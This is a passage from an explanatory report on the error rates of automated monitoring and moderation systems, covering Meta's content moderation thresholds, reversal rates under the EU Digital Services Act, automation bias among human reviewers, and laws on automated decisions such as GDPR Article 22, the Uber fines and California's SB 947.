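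Under a strict rule, suspensions continue only if the reviewers find at most one wrongful case in a sample of 100. A monitor with an error rate at the limit would pass just 4% of the time, and one that was wrong in 1% of suspensions would pass 74% of the time. This rule gives workers the benefit of the doubt that the lenient rule gives the employer. Leniency may be acceptable for a withheld bonus, which the employer can repay with interest. The strict rule is better for suspensions and dismissals. An employer that finds it too strict can review a larger sample, which reduces the chance of failing an acceptable monitor as well as the chance of passing an unacceptable one.

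When the rule takes effect, the monitor can keep sending safety alerts, and managers can still discipline people on independent evidence. The employer should reopen every penalty imposed since the last audit it passed, and test the corrected monitor before it resumes penalties. Whoever agreed to the tolerance should also have to approve any change to the threshold. Otherwise a company could undo the limit by changing a setting, and companies do change thresholds when their policies change, as Meta did in 2025.

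## What happened when platforms changed their thresholds: evidence from content moderation

Employers rarely publish what happened after they changed a monitoring system's threshold. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has repeatedly published such results for its content moderation since January 2025, when it began to require more certainty before removing a post.

People who sell or teach through a platform lose income when it penalises them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't ask for another.

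Smaller penalties can also add up to a ban. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes Meta's strike system. When Meta removes a post, it may add a strike to the account. The first strike usually brings a warning, later ones bring restrictions, and enough strikes bring a permanent ban. Strikes expire after a year, so a wrongful removal in January can still contribute to a ban in November. Creators can't easily work out how close they are to a penalty, because Meta states on one page that a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes and on another that it may follow ten.

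### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

In December 2024 Meta removed millions of pieces of content every day. It estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, a false discovery rate of 10% to 20%, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, added layers of review before some removals, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. For less severe violations, it relied more on user reports before acting.

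Mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025. By the summer they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Because Meta made all these changes at about the same time, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from the higher thresholds.

A platform can also cut its mistakes by 75% just by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts a week, 150 of them wrongly. If it then removes only 250 a week and is no more accurate, it makes about 38 mistakes, which is 75% fewer, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. Meta did remove much less. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, cites an analysis which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

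A better measure is what Meta calls *precision*, the share of removals that were correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one removal in twelve was still wrong. Meta has more than halved its false discovery rate if two in ten removals were wrong in December 2024, but has barely changed it if one in ten were.

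Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in the third quarter of 2025. This percentage counts the same mistakes as before, but as a share of everything people posted. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that the count was more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 wrongful removals a day in total.

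Quarterly averages can also hide bad weeks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. Someone who received several strikes in that period would have had several flags with one cause, like the driver with the blind junction.

### What happened to harmful content

Raising a threshold should let more violations through. Meta tracks them through *prevalence*, the estimated share of views that went to content which broke its rules. The clearest change was in violent and graphic content on Facebook:

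| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for reviewers |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

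In each of its reports, Meta described prevalence as largely stable apart from a few exceptions. In one of those exceptions, prevalence roughly tripled over 18 months, from about 7 views in 10,000 to about 20. The higher thresholds caused some of this increase. Meta attributed the spring 2025 rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit it. But the largest recorded jump followed a change in how reviewers label samples, and may not reflect any change in what people saw.

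Prevalence changed little in most other categories. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, after Meta deployed large language models to find what its older systems missed. Precision on Facebook stayed at about 91%. Lower prevalence at the same precision suggests a better monitor rather than a different threshold, but Meta had also said it would start using AI to measure prevalence, so the new measurement method could account for some of the fall.

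The larger problem is that Meta writes the rules that define a violation, and it loosened them in January 2025. A post that broke only the old rules no longer counts as harmful content, and removing it would now count as a mistake. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that it is therefore misleading to treat stable prevalence as a sign that the changes did no harm. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's figures and the campaigners' could both be right if Meta now allows many of those comments.

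Meta's reports don't give a detection rate either, and readers can't calculate one from precision and prevalence. Precision covers only posts that Meta removed, while prevalence counts views, so one popular violent video raises it more than a thousand that nobody watched. Precision is also measured for pieces of content, and Meta doesn't appear to publish an equivalent for disabled accounts, which creators would most want to know.

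### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

EU law requires platforms to disclose more than Meta does voluntarily. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, according to Social Media Today, it reported that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of these decisions were "confirmed as correct".

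TikTok's reported error rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4% in six months, but the two figures may not be comparable because TikTok describes them differently. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* also notes that the later total of 112 million removals included comments for the first time. If the 2.4% rate is accurate, about 2.5 million automated removals were mistakes in that half-year.

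Meta's 91% and TikTok's 97.6% measure different things, so they don't show that Meta errs three or four times as often. Meta's figure is worldwide and includes decisions by human reviewers, while TikTok's covers automated decisions in the EU. The platforms also check their decisions differently. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a fresh sample of removed content. A platform that counted a decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed would get a much higher figure from the same removals.

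Since July 2025 platforms have had to use a standard reporting template, and the European Commission says it is now easy to compare how many moderation decisions they make. The Danish study of eight social media platforms raises doubts about such comparisons. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X mostly suspend users, YouTube mostly removes content, and TikTok and Pinterest most often limit who sees it. The same 1% error rate could therefore mean wrongly suspended accounts on one platform and videos wrongly shown to fewer people on another. Snapchat put 91% of its decisions in an unexplained "other" category, and Facebook put 70%.

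An EU-wide average can also hide large differences between languages. Facebook and Instagram together have 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. The automated systems are probably worse at languages with few speakers, and those languages also have very few moderators to catch the mistakes.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counted 165 million moderation decisions that users had challenged through platforms' internal complaint systems since the law took effect. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Users can also go to an out-of-court dispute body, but few do. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates that in the second half of 2025 the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints whose outcomes they disclosed.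 The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 11.8% at Snapchat and 9.6% at YouTube.

These are overturn rates, which can differ widely between two equally accurate monitors. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrong. Half of the people it wronged appeal, and so do 5% of the others, which makes 95 appeals. If the reviewers are always right, they reverse 50, an overturn rate of 53%. If 40% of the others appeal instead, the reviewers still reverse 50 decisions, but out of 410, so the overturn rate falls to 12%. YouTube's low figure could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, that it reviews complaints less generously or that more of its users appeal against correct decisions. In the same six months it imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints.

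Reversals are more useful as a share of all decisions. According to the Danish study, TikTok made 293,000 moderation decisions a month per million users. With 178 million EU users, that is about 313 million decisions in six months. TikTok's 7.1 million reversals were 2.3% of them. If the reversals were right, this is roughly the lowest its error rate could be, since many people with a good case never complain, perhaps because they don't know how. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanism for challenging decisions doesn't comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

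### When the accusation is the penalty

During 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, many of them for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the case of a former teacher in London, whom it calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and concluded that he had broken the rules. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account, apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

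A 21-year-old woman in Texas who wants to become a juvenile justice lawyer lost her account for just over two weeks under the same policy. Meta never told her which post led to this. She wondered whether its software had misjudged her age in a photograph of her and a friend in bikini tops.

Meta can restore a wrongly banned account, but that doesn't undo two months spent fearing that the police might come to the door. The fear was plausible, since Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over two million reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the second quarter of 2025. It is unknown whether any of those reports named people whom Meta had wrongly banned.

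The error rate is unclear. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one, and 500 complaints can't establish a rate. Even a low rate would affect many people. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 1% of those removals were wrong, it accused 6,350 innocent people. An error rate as low as 1% would be hard to achieve because the offence is presumably rare. If one account in 10,000 is guilty and a monitor wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 innocent accounts, about half of its flags will be wrong.

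Missing a real abuser is also a terrible mistake, so the cost-ratio rule doesn't clearly favour a high threshold here. As with the drowsy driver, Meta could respond to a weak flag by hiding the image and blocking contact with children, and wait for much better evidence before it bans someone and names the offence. Instagram has few intermediate steps like these. According to the Oversight Board, the main restriction before a permanent ban is losing the ability to broadcast live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers have. The Board suggests temporary suspensions, or periods when the user can read but not post.

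That decision, in June 2026, was the Board's first on a permanent account ban. The case was poorly suited to examining the complaints, because it concerned a man who had posted threats against a journalist, and the Board upheld his ban. But the Board received more than 750 public comments on it, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. The Board set out principles, including detailed reasons for each ban, fair appeals and published data on disabled accounts, but made no formal recommendations. Under its current rules, it can't hear appeals from banned users.

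In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI a larger role in deciding both bans and appeals, Constantin reports. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations, and that its older tools were responsible for the five bans that the New York Times raised with it. But some employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

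Both accounts may be accurate. If Meta had made 13% fewer mistakes across all its removals in the third quarter of 2025, it would still have wrongly removed about 46 million pieces of content. A lower average also does little for the person whose case goes wrong if nobody is left to explain it. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on the day of its national protests. The company first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles. The owner of a dress shop can't expect a quick answer if Meta needs a day to work out why it suspended a nationally known organisation.

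### Moderators and the reference answer

The people who review flagged posts are workers under a monitor of their own. Casey Newton described how it worked in The Verge in 2019, after interviewing moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week. An auditor from the same contractor judged a random 50 or 60 of them again, and Facebook's own staff checked some of the auditor's answers. The moderator's accuracy score was the share of sampled decisions that matched the reference answer:

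accuracy score = matching decisions / audited decisions

Moderators had a target score of 95% and could lose their jobs after a handful of errors in a week. One of them objected that the score measured only whether he and the auditor agreed, so if they both let through an obvious drug sale, his decision counted as correct.

The opposite case, in which the moderator is right and the reference answer is wrong, is worse for the moderator because the score records a mistake. Suppose the auditor checks 55 decisions a week. Two mismatches give a score of 96.4%, and a third lowers it to 94.5%, below the 95% target. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a moderator who never makes a mistake will miss the target in 23% of weeks, and one who is 97% accurate will miss it in 63% of weeks.

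Because reference answers can be wrong, Meta may have two people label the same item when it measures its own precision, with a third to break a tie. If each person is independently wrong 3% of the time, the final answer is wrong in only about 0.3% of cases, and the faultless moderator would miss the target less than once in 1,000 weeks. An employer that checks labels this carefully for a published statistic should check them at least as carefully before it dismisses someone.

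Extra reviewers help less when the rule is unclear, because they tend to misread it in the same way. Reference answers also change. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If the standard can move that far within a quarter, a moderator who applies last month's reading will lose points despite being just as careful.

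A score based on agreement rewards moderators for predicting the auditor's answer, even when they think it is wrong. Their decisions often train the automated systems, as the Danish study points out, so a mistaken reference answer can lead to thousands of wrongful removals. Comparisons between AI and human reviewers have the same weakness, because a model that reproduces the reference answers, including the wrong ones, will score better than a person who corrects them.

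Moderators are well placed to find these errors, since they see the disputed post and know the rule. An employer can show them each mismatch before it counts against them, and let them appeal to someone other than the auditor who marked it. When an appeal succeeds, the employer should correct the reference answer and rescore everyone who was marked down for the same reason, including those who didn't appeal.

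## Human review before a penalty

Many employers have someone review a monitoring system's flags on workers before imposing a penalty. Reviewers can stop a wrong flag before a worker loses pay or a job. The number they stop depends on what they can find out and how readily they trust the system.

### What a reviewer can add

A monitoring system has only the data its sensors record. A reviewer can watch the same clip and see that the driver was scratching his beard, not holding a phone. The reviewer can also look for records the system never had, such as a repair log for a broken conveyor, and ask the worker what happened, as someone needed to do for the housekeeper without towels and the bar candidate whose laptop crashed.

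In the example of 10,000 shifts, the monitor raises 198 wrong flags and 90 correct ones. Suppose a reviewer clears 80% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. About 40 wrong flags and 86 correct ones remain, and the false discovery rate falls from 69% to 32%. The general rule is:

odds that a confirmed flag is correct = odds before review × (share of correct flags confirmed / share of wrong flags confirmed)

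Before review, the odds that a flag is correct are 90 to 198, or about 0.45. The reviewer confirms 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 4.75, so the odds that a confirmed flag is correct are about 2.2 to 1.

That is a big improvement, but nearly a third of the penalties would still fall on innocent people. After review, the false-positive rate is 0.4%, which is low enough for coaching messages but almost nine times the limit for suspensions if 95% of them must be correct. To meet that standard, the reviewer would have to clear 98% of the wrong flags. A second, equally good reviewer would leave about 8 wrong flags and 81 correct ones, or 9% wrong, but only if the two make their mistakes independently.

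Reviewers who see only the monitor's footage will probably do worse than this. Suppose the monitor misread the event in half of the 198 wrong flags, and in the other half it recorded the event correctly but the innocent explanation was off camera. A reviewer who watches the clips might clear 90% of the misread events and none of the others. That would leave 109 wrong flags, and 56% of the penalties would be wrong.

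*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well people catch a machine's mistakes when its decisions can't influence them. In the experiment, 801 untrained volunteers judged pairs of similar faces without knowing what commercial face recognition software had decided. Some pairs were different people whom the software would have mistaken for the same person. The volunteers caught 91% of the mistakes the software makes at a lenient threshold, but only 79% of those it still makes at the strictest one. They also rejected a third of the genuine matches. Workplace reviewers with the same success rates would uphold between 17 and 42 of the 198 wrong flags, but only 60 of the 90 correct ones. The volunteers may have leaned towards "different people" because nine of the 12 pairs they saw were different people.

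The drop at the strict threshold matters when combining a high threshold with human review, because a stricter monitor makes fewer mistakes but those that remain look more like real violations. At the high threshold in the earlier example, the monitor raises 30 wrong flags and 60 correct ones. If a reviewer still clears 80% of the wrong flags, the false discovery rate falls to about 10%. If the remaining mistakes are harder to spot and the reviewer clears only 60%, the rate is 17%. The choice of software also matters, because at the strictest threshold the share of mistakes that the volunteers missed varied almost twofold between four products of similar accuracy.

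### When reviewers defer to the monitor

These figures are all for a reviewer who examines every flag. The next table shows what happens if the reviewer from the first example, who clears 80% of wrong flags and 5% of correct ones, approves some of the 288 flags without checking them.

| Share approved without checking | Wrong flags left | Correct flags left | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
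| None | 40 | 86 | 32% |
| 25% | 79 | 87 | 48% |
| 50% | 119 | 88 | 58% |
| 90% | 182 | 90 | 67% |
| All | 198 | 90 | 69% |

A reviewer who approves nine flags in ten without reading them achieves almost nothing, even though a human signs off on every penalty. Such a reviewer clears 6% of these flags, while a careful one would clear 57%. The employer may not notice the problem, because a manager who sees that reviewers clear only 6% of flags can easily conclude that the monitor is very accurate.

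Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

An AI-detection score can change how teachers see the same essay. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers one average course paper to mark, along with a report from an invented AI detector. The paper averaged 73.3 points out of 100 when the report put its AI content at 7%, and 60.6 when the figure was 87%. The average was 51.6 when the 87% report also highlighted four stock phrases in red. Highlighting made no significant difference when the AI score was low, so it probably served as confirmation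 for teachers who were already suspicious.

Some of that drop could be reasonable, since a teacher who thinks a chatbot wrote the paper has grounds for giving less credit. But the teachers knew nothing about the detector's accuracy, and they also gave the paper lower marks for its logical structure, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. The experiment used one paper and two extreme scores, so a score of 40% might have much less effect. Still, it shows that a flag can lower a student's mark by 20 points before anyone has opened a misconduct case.

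Professional experience reduces deference but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If deference similarly led a workplace reviewer to clear 20% of wrong flags instead of 80%, the false discovery rate after review would be 65%, barely better than with no review. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong, so the radiologists had more reason to trust the AI and more errors to catch than they might in practice.

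The effect also appears in tasks that people find easy. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by whether they had more dark or light cells. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, participants who received it made mistakes 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for those who worked alone. In a second phase, participants who had received information about the AI's errors got 15% of these images wrong, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. The information probably helped, but even the informed group made more mistakes than people who never had AI advice, who got 6% wrong.

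Other experiments found weaker deference or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. An experienced dispatcher who knows the route may therefore do better than the participants who showed the bias. But an outside contractor who is paid per case to review an employer's flags, and has never driven a van, is more like those participants.

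It can also be hard to tell whether reviewers are deferring to an AI or being helped by it. At Anoki, a company that generates video adverts, AI checkers look for faults in each scene, and reviewers accept or reject each finding. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) report that one reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when the AI's findings were on screen, but in 19% of the same scenes two weeks later, when the findings were hidden. Nobody established which marks were right, so the AI may have helped the reviewer notice real faults or led them to see faults that weren't there. On other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, only 46% of the AI's product flags were correct, yet reviewers accepted 75% of its product flags in the main review. The adverts in that review probably had more faults, which would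 explain some of the gap.

The same reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags for mispronounced words. They may have found these easier to judge because they could replay the line. A reviewer can't catch a false idle-time flag this way, because the scanner log looks the same whether the worker was asleep or waiting for a mechanic.

### Designing a review that finds mistakes

One remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the monitor's conclusion. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers in China, who chose a response to classroom situations and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of interest, much like inferring from an idle scanner that a worker is idle.

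Trainees who saw misleading advice before answering copied it completely in 46.8% of cases. Those who had to record their own answer first copied it in 25.8%, and they answered correctly more often (53.5% against 37.3%). When the advice was correct, the order made no significant difference to accuracy (65.2% against 66.2%), though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Half of the advice was misleading, and a panel of experts decided which answers were correct.

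In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, participants also answered before seeing an AI's advice. They switched to wrong advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two groups. These rates are far lower than those in the mammogram study, but the tasks were too different to attribute the gap only to answering first.

If reviewers see only cases the monitor flagged, they can tell that each one is suspected even when the monitor's score is hidden. An employer can mix in some unflagged cases, as in an audit. It also has to allow for what reviewers miss without help. Agarwaal and colleagues found that when several people saw the same scene, usually only one of them marked a product fault that the AI had not flagged. The reviewer can therefore review the whole event and record a verdict, then see exactly what the monitor flagged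 and decide whether to change that verdict. If the employer keeps both verdicts, it can later check whether the changes were improvements.

The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the system. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that were wrong because of how the rules defined the emissions. Workplace reviewers may be similarly good at spotting a misread stop sign and poor at noticing that a rule shouldn't apply. For each type of flag, the employer can list the records that would prove it wrong, such as repair logs, shift changes or a colleague's account. The employer can then require the reviewer to check those records and contact the worker before confirming the flag.

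Extra work affects what reviewers decide. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer figures than the other participants did. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a review of penalties, accepting more wrong flags in order to reject fewer correct ones is a bad trade if wrongly suspending someone is much worse than missing a violation. Many systems make it easy to confirm a flag and laborious to clear one. An employer that wants to protect innocent workers should do the reverse and let a flag lapse unless the reviewer writes down why the evidence is sufficient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing with the machine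 as well as for disagreeing, and that somebody audit a sample of the agreements.

Choosing the right reviewers may help more than paying them for results. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and it made no difference, though a larger bonus might have worked better. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. An employer should include reviewers from outside the team that bought the monitor, because that team may be too inclined to trust it.

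A reviewer who has to check 288 flags in an eight-hour day has 100 seconds for each, which isn't enough to phone the worker. Spending ten minutes on each would take 48 hours and cost $960 at $20 an hour. Since a careful reviewer clears 158 wrong flags, that is about $6 per wrongful penalty avoided, which is very little compared with the harm of suspending an innocent person. Long sessions also cause problems. Working without the AI's findings, the reviewer at Anoki spent a median of 4.4 minutes on each of the first 20 adverts and 1.5 minutes on each of the last 20, and the share of scenes marked as faulty halved. This was one person, but an employer can easily limit session length and check whether decisions change towards the end.

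Human review doesn't help if the reviewer can't overrule the monitor. Reviewers need the power to cancel a flag without a manager's approval, and the employer shouldn't rate them on how often they agree with the software. The worker also shouldn't lose pay during the review. If a platform immediately suspends a driver and takes a week to review the case, the driver loses a week's income whatever the reviewer decides.

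An employer can test whether reviewers find mistakes by planting some. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for AI developers, who would deliberately introduce flaws, such as a hidden vulnerability in code, and count how many both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. An employer can take old recordings of shifts in which it knows nobody broke a rule, remove the names, attach a false flag to each and put them in the queue. Suppose it plants 20 and requires a reviewer to clear at least 12. A reviewer who clears 80% of wrong flags will fail only 1% of the time, and one who clears 40%, because they uphold half the flags without reading them, will pass 6% of the time. The employer also has to plant some genuine violations, or a reviewer could pass by clearing everything.

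### Uber and the missing human

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 does not specify how much a human has to do before a decision no longer counts as "solely" automated.

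On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only raised the suspicion and that employees on a specialised risk team made the decision. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that these employees had the knowledge and influence to make a real difference. It regarded their role as little more than symbolic. In companion rulings the same day, the court ordered Uber and a rival, Ola, to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected them.

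The court's approach resembles guidance from EU privacy regulators, who expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. A person who approves nine flags in ten without reading them would presumably fail that test. But the employer's record would look the same if the reviewer had read those flags and agreed with them, so to prove its review is real, a company needs evidence such as time logs or the results of flags planted to test the reviewer.

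The case that led to the large fine began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. On 24 August 2026 the CNIL announced a third fine, of €824,990,000, for automated deactivations.

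Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. This happened between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of EU privacy regulators. The Dutch regulator found what the CNIL, its French counterpart, called a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, and also found that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has since stopped the violations. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has made a final ruling.

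The regulator punished Uber because no human took part in the deactivations. Neither regulator's announcement gives an error rate, and the violation would have been the same if Uber's software had been right about 99% of the drivers. Article 22 would probably not have applied if competent staff had examined every case, even if they had still deactivated many innocent drivers.

The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a human make the final decision. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The same argument could apply to an employer whose managers nearly always follow the monitoring system.

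The European Commission, however, wants to loosen the rule. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may automate such decisions. It would also clarify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a platform to argue that its contract with drivers justifies automatic suspensions. Drivers could still demand a human review afterwards, but that would help someone who lives on weekly earnings much less than a review before the suspension.

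### Newer rules for platforms and employers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is stricter about deactivations than Article 22. Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and may not punish those people for overriding an automated decision. Workers must receive written reasons for a suspension or termination by the day it takes effect. They can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

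EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and progress was slow, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). The Czech government had published a draft by August but expected its main provisions to apply only from 1 January 2027. Germany had not published a draft by 28 September, three days after the chamber that represents its states asked the government for one, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*. In countries without a national law, workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so drivers there still depend mainly on the GDPR.

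The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary employers. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they monitor and evaluate workers or inform decisions to dismiss them. Employers must tell workers they are using such a system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Vendors must design the system so that those people can override it and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

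A duty to stay aware of a bias is hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a reviewer's decision was biased without knowing what the right decision would have been. Planted cases can test reviewers' accuracy because the right decision is already known. They are less useful for testing fairness, which the paper argues human oversight also has to cover, because EU discrimination law relies more on context and judgement than on statistics.

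California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. It applies to public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a similar bill in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

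An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give the employee a separate notice in plain language with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and give the contact details of someone who can explain more. The employee can also request a description of their data that the system used.

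The corroboration duty has a large gap. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer corroborate the system's output with either the data that went into it or other evidence, such as witness interviews and personnel files. A supervisor who checks an idle-time warning against the scanner log that produced it may therefore satisfy the law, even though the log contains the same error. The duty to disregard incomplete output might help a worker who has a good explanation, but only if the reviewer hears the explanation, and the law doesn't require the reviewer to ask for it.

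CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators also narrowed the bill in successive versions. They removed workers' right to sue, changed "worker" to "employee", took "deactivation" out of the main duties, and replaced a right to a copy of the last 12 months of data with a right to a description. "Deactivation" remains in one clause on the burden of proof, so it is unclear how far the law protects platform drivers, whom California mostly treats as independent contractors. New York City and Seattle have separate deactivation laws.

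Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer disciplines 100 people without a proper review, and each case counts as one violation, the penalties come to $50,000. Proper reviews might take an hour each, which would cost $5,000 at $50 an hour. An employer that cared only about these sums would do the reviews if it thought the chance of paying the penalties was above 10%. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which adds to the risk. Once they show that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or that the system wasn't the primary basis.

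### No law sets a number

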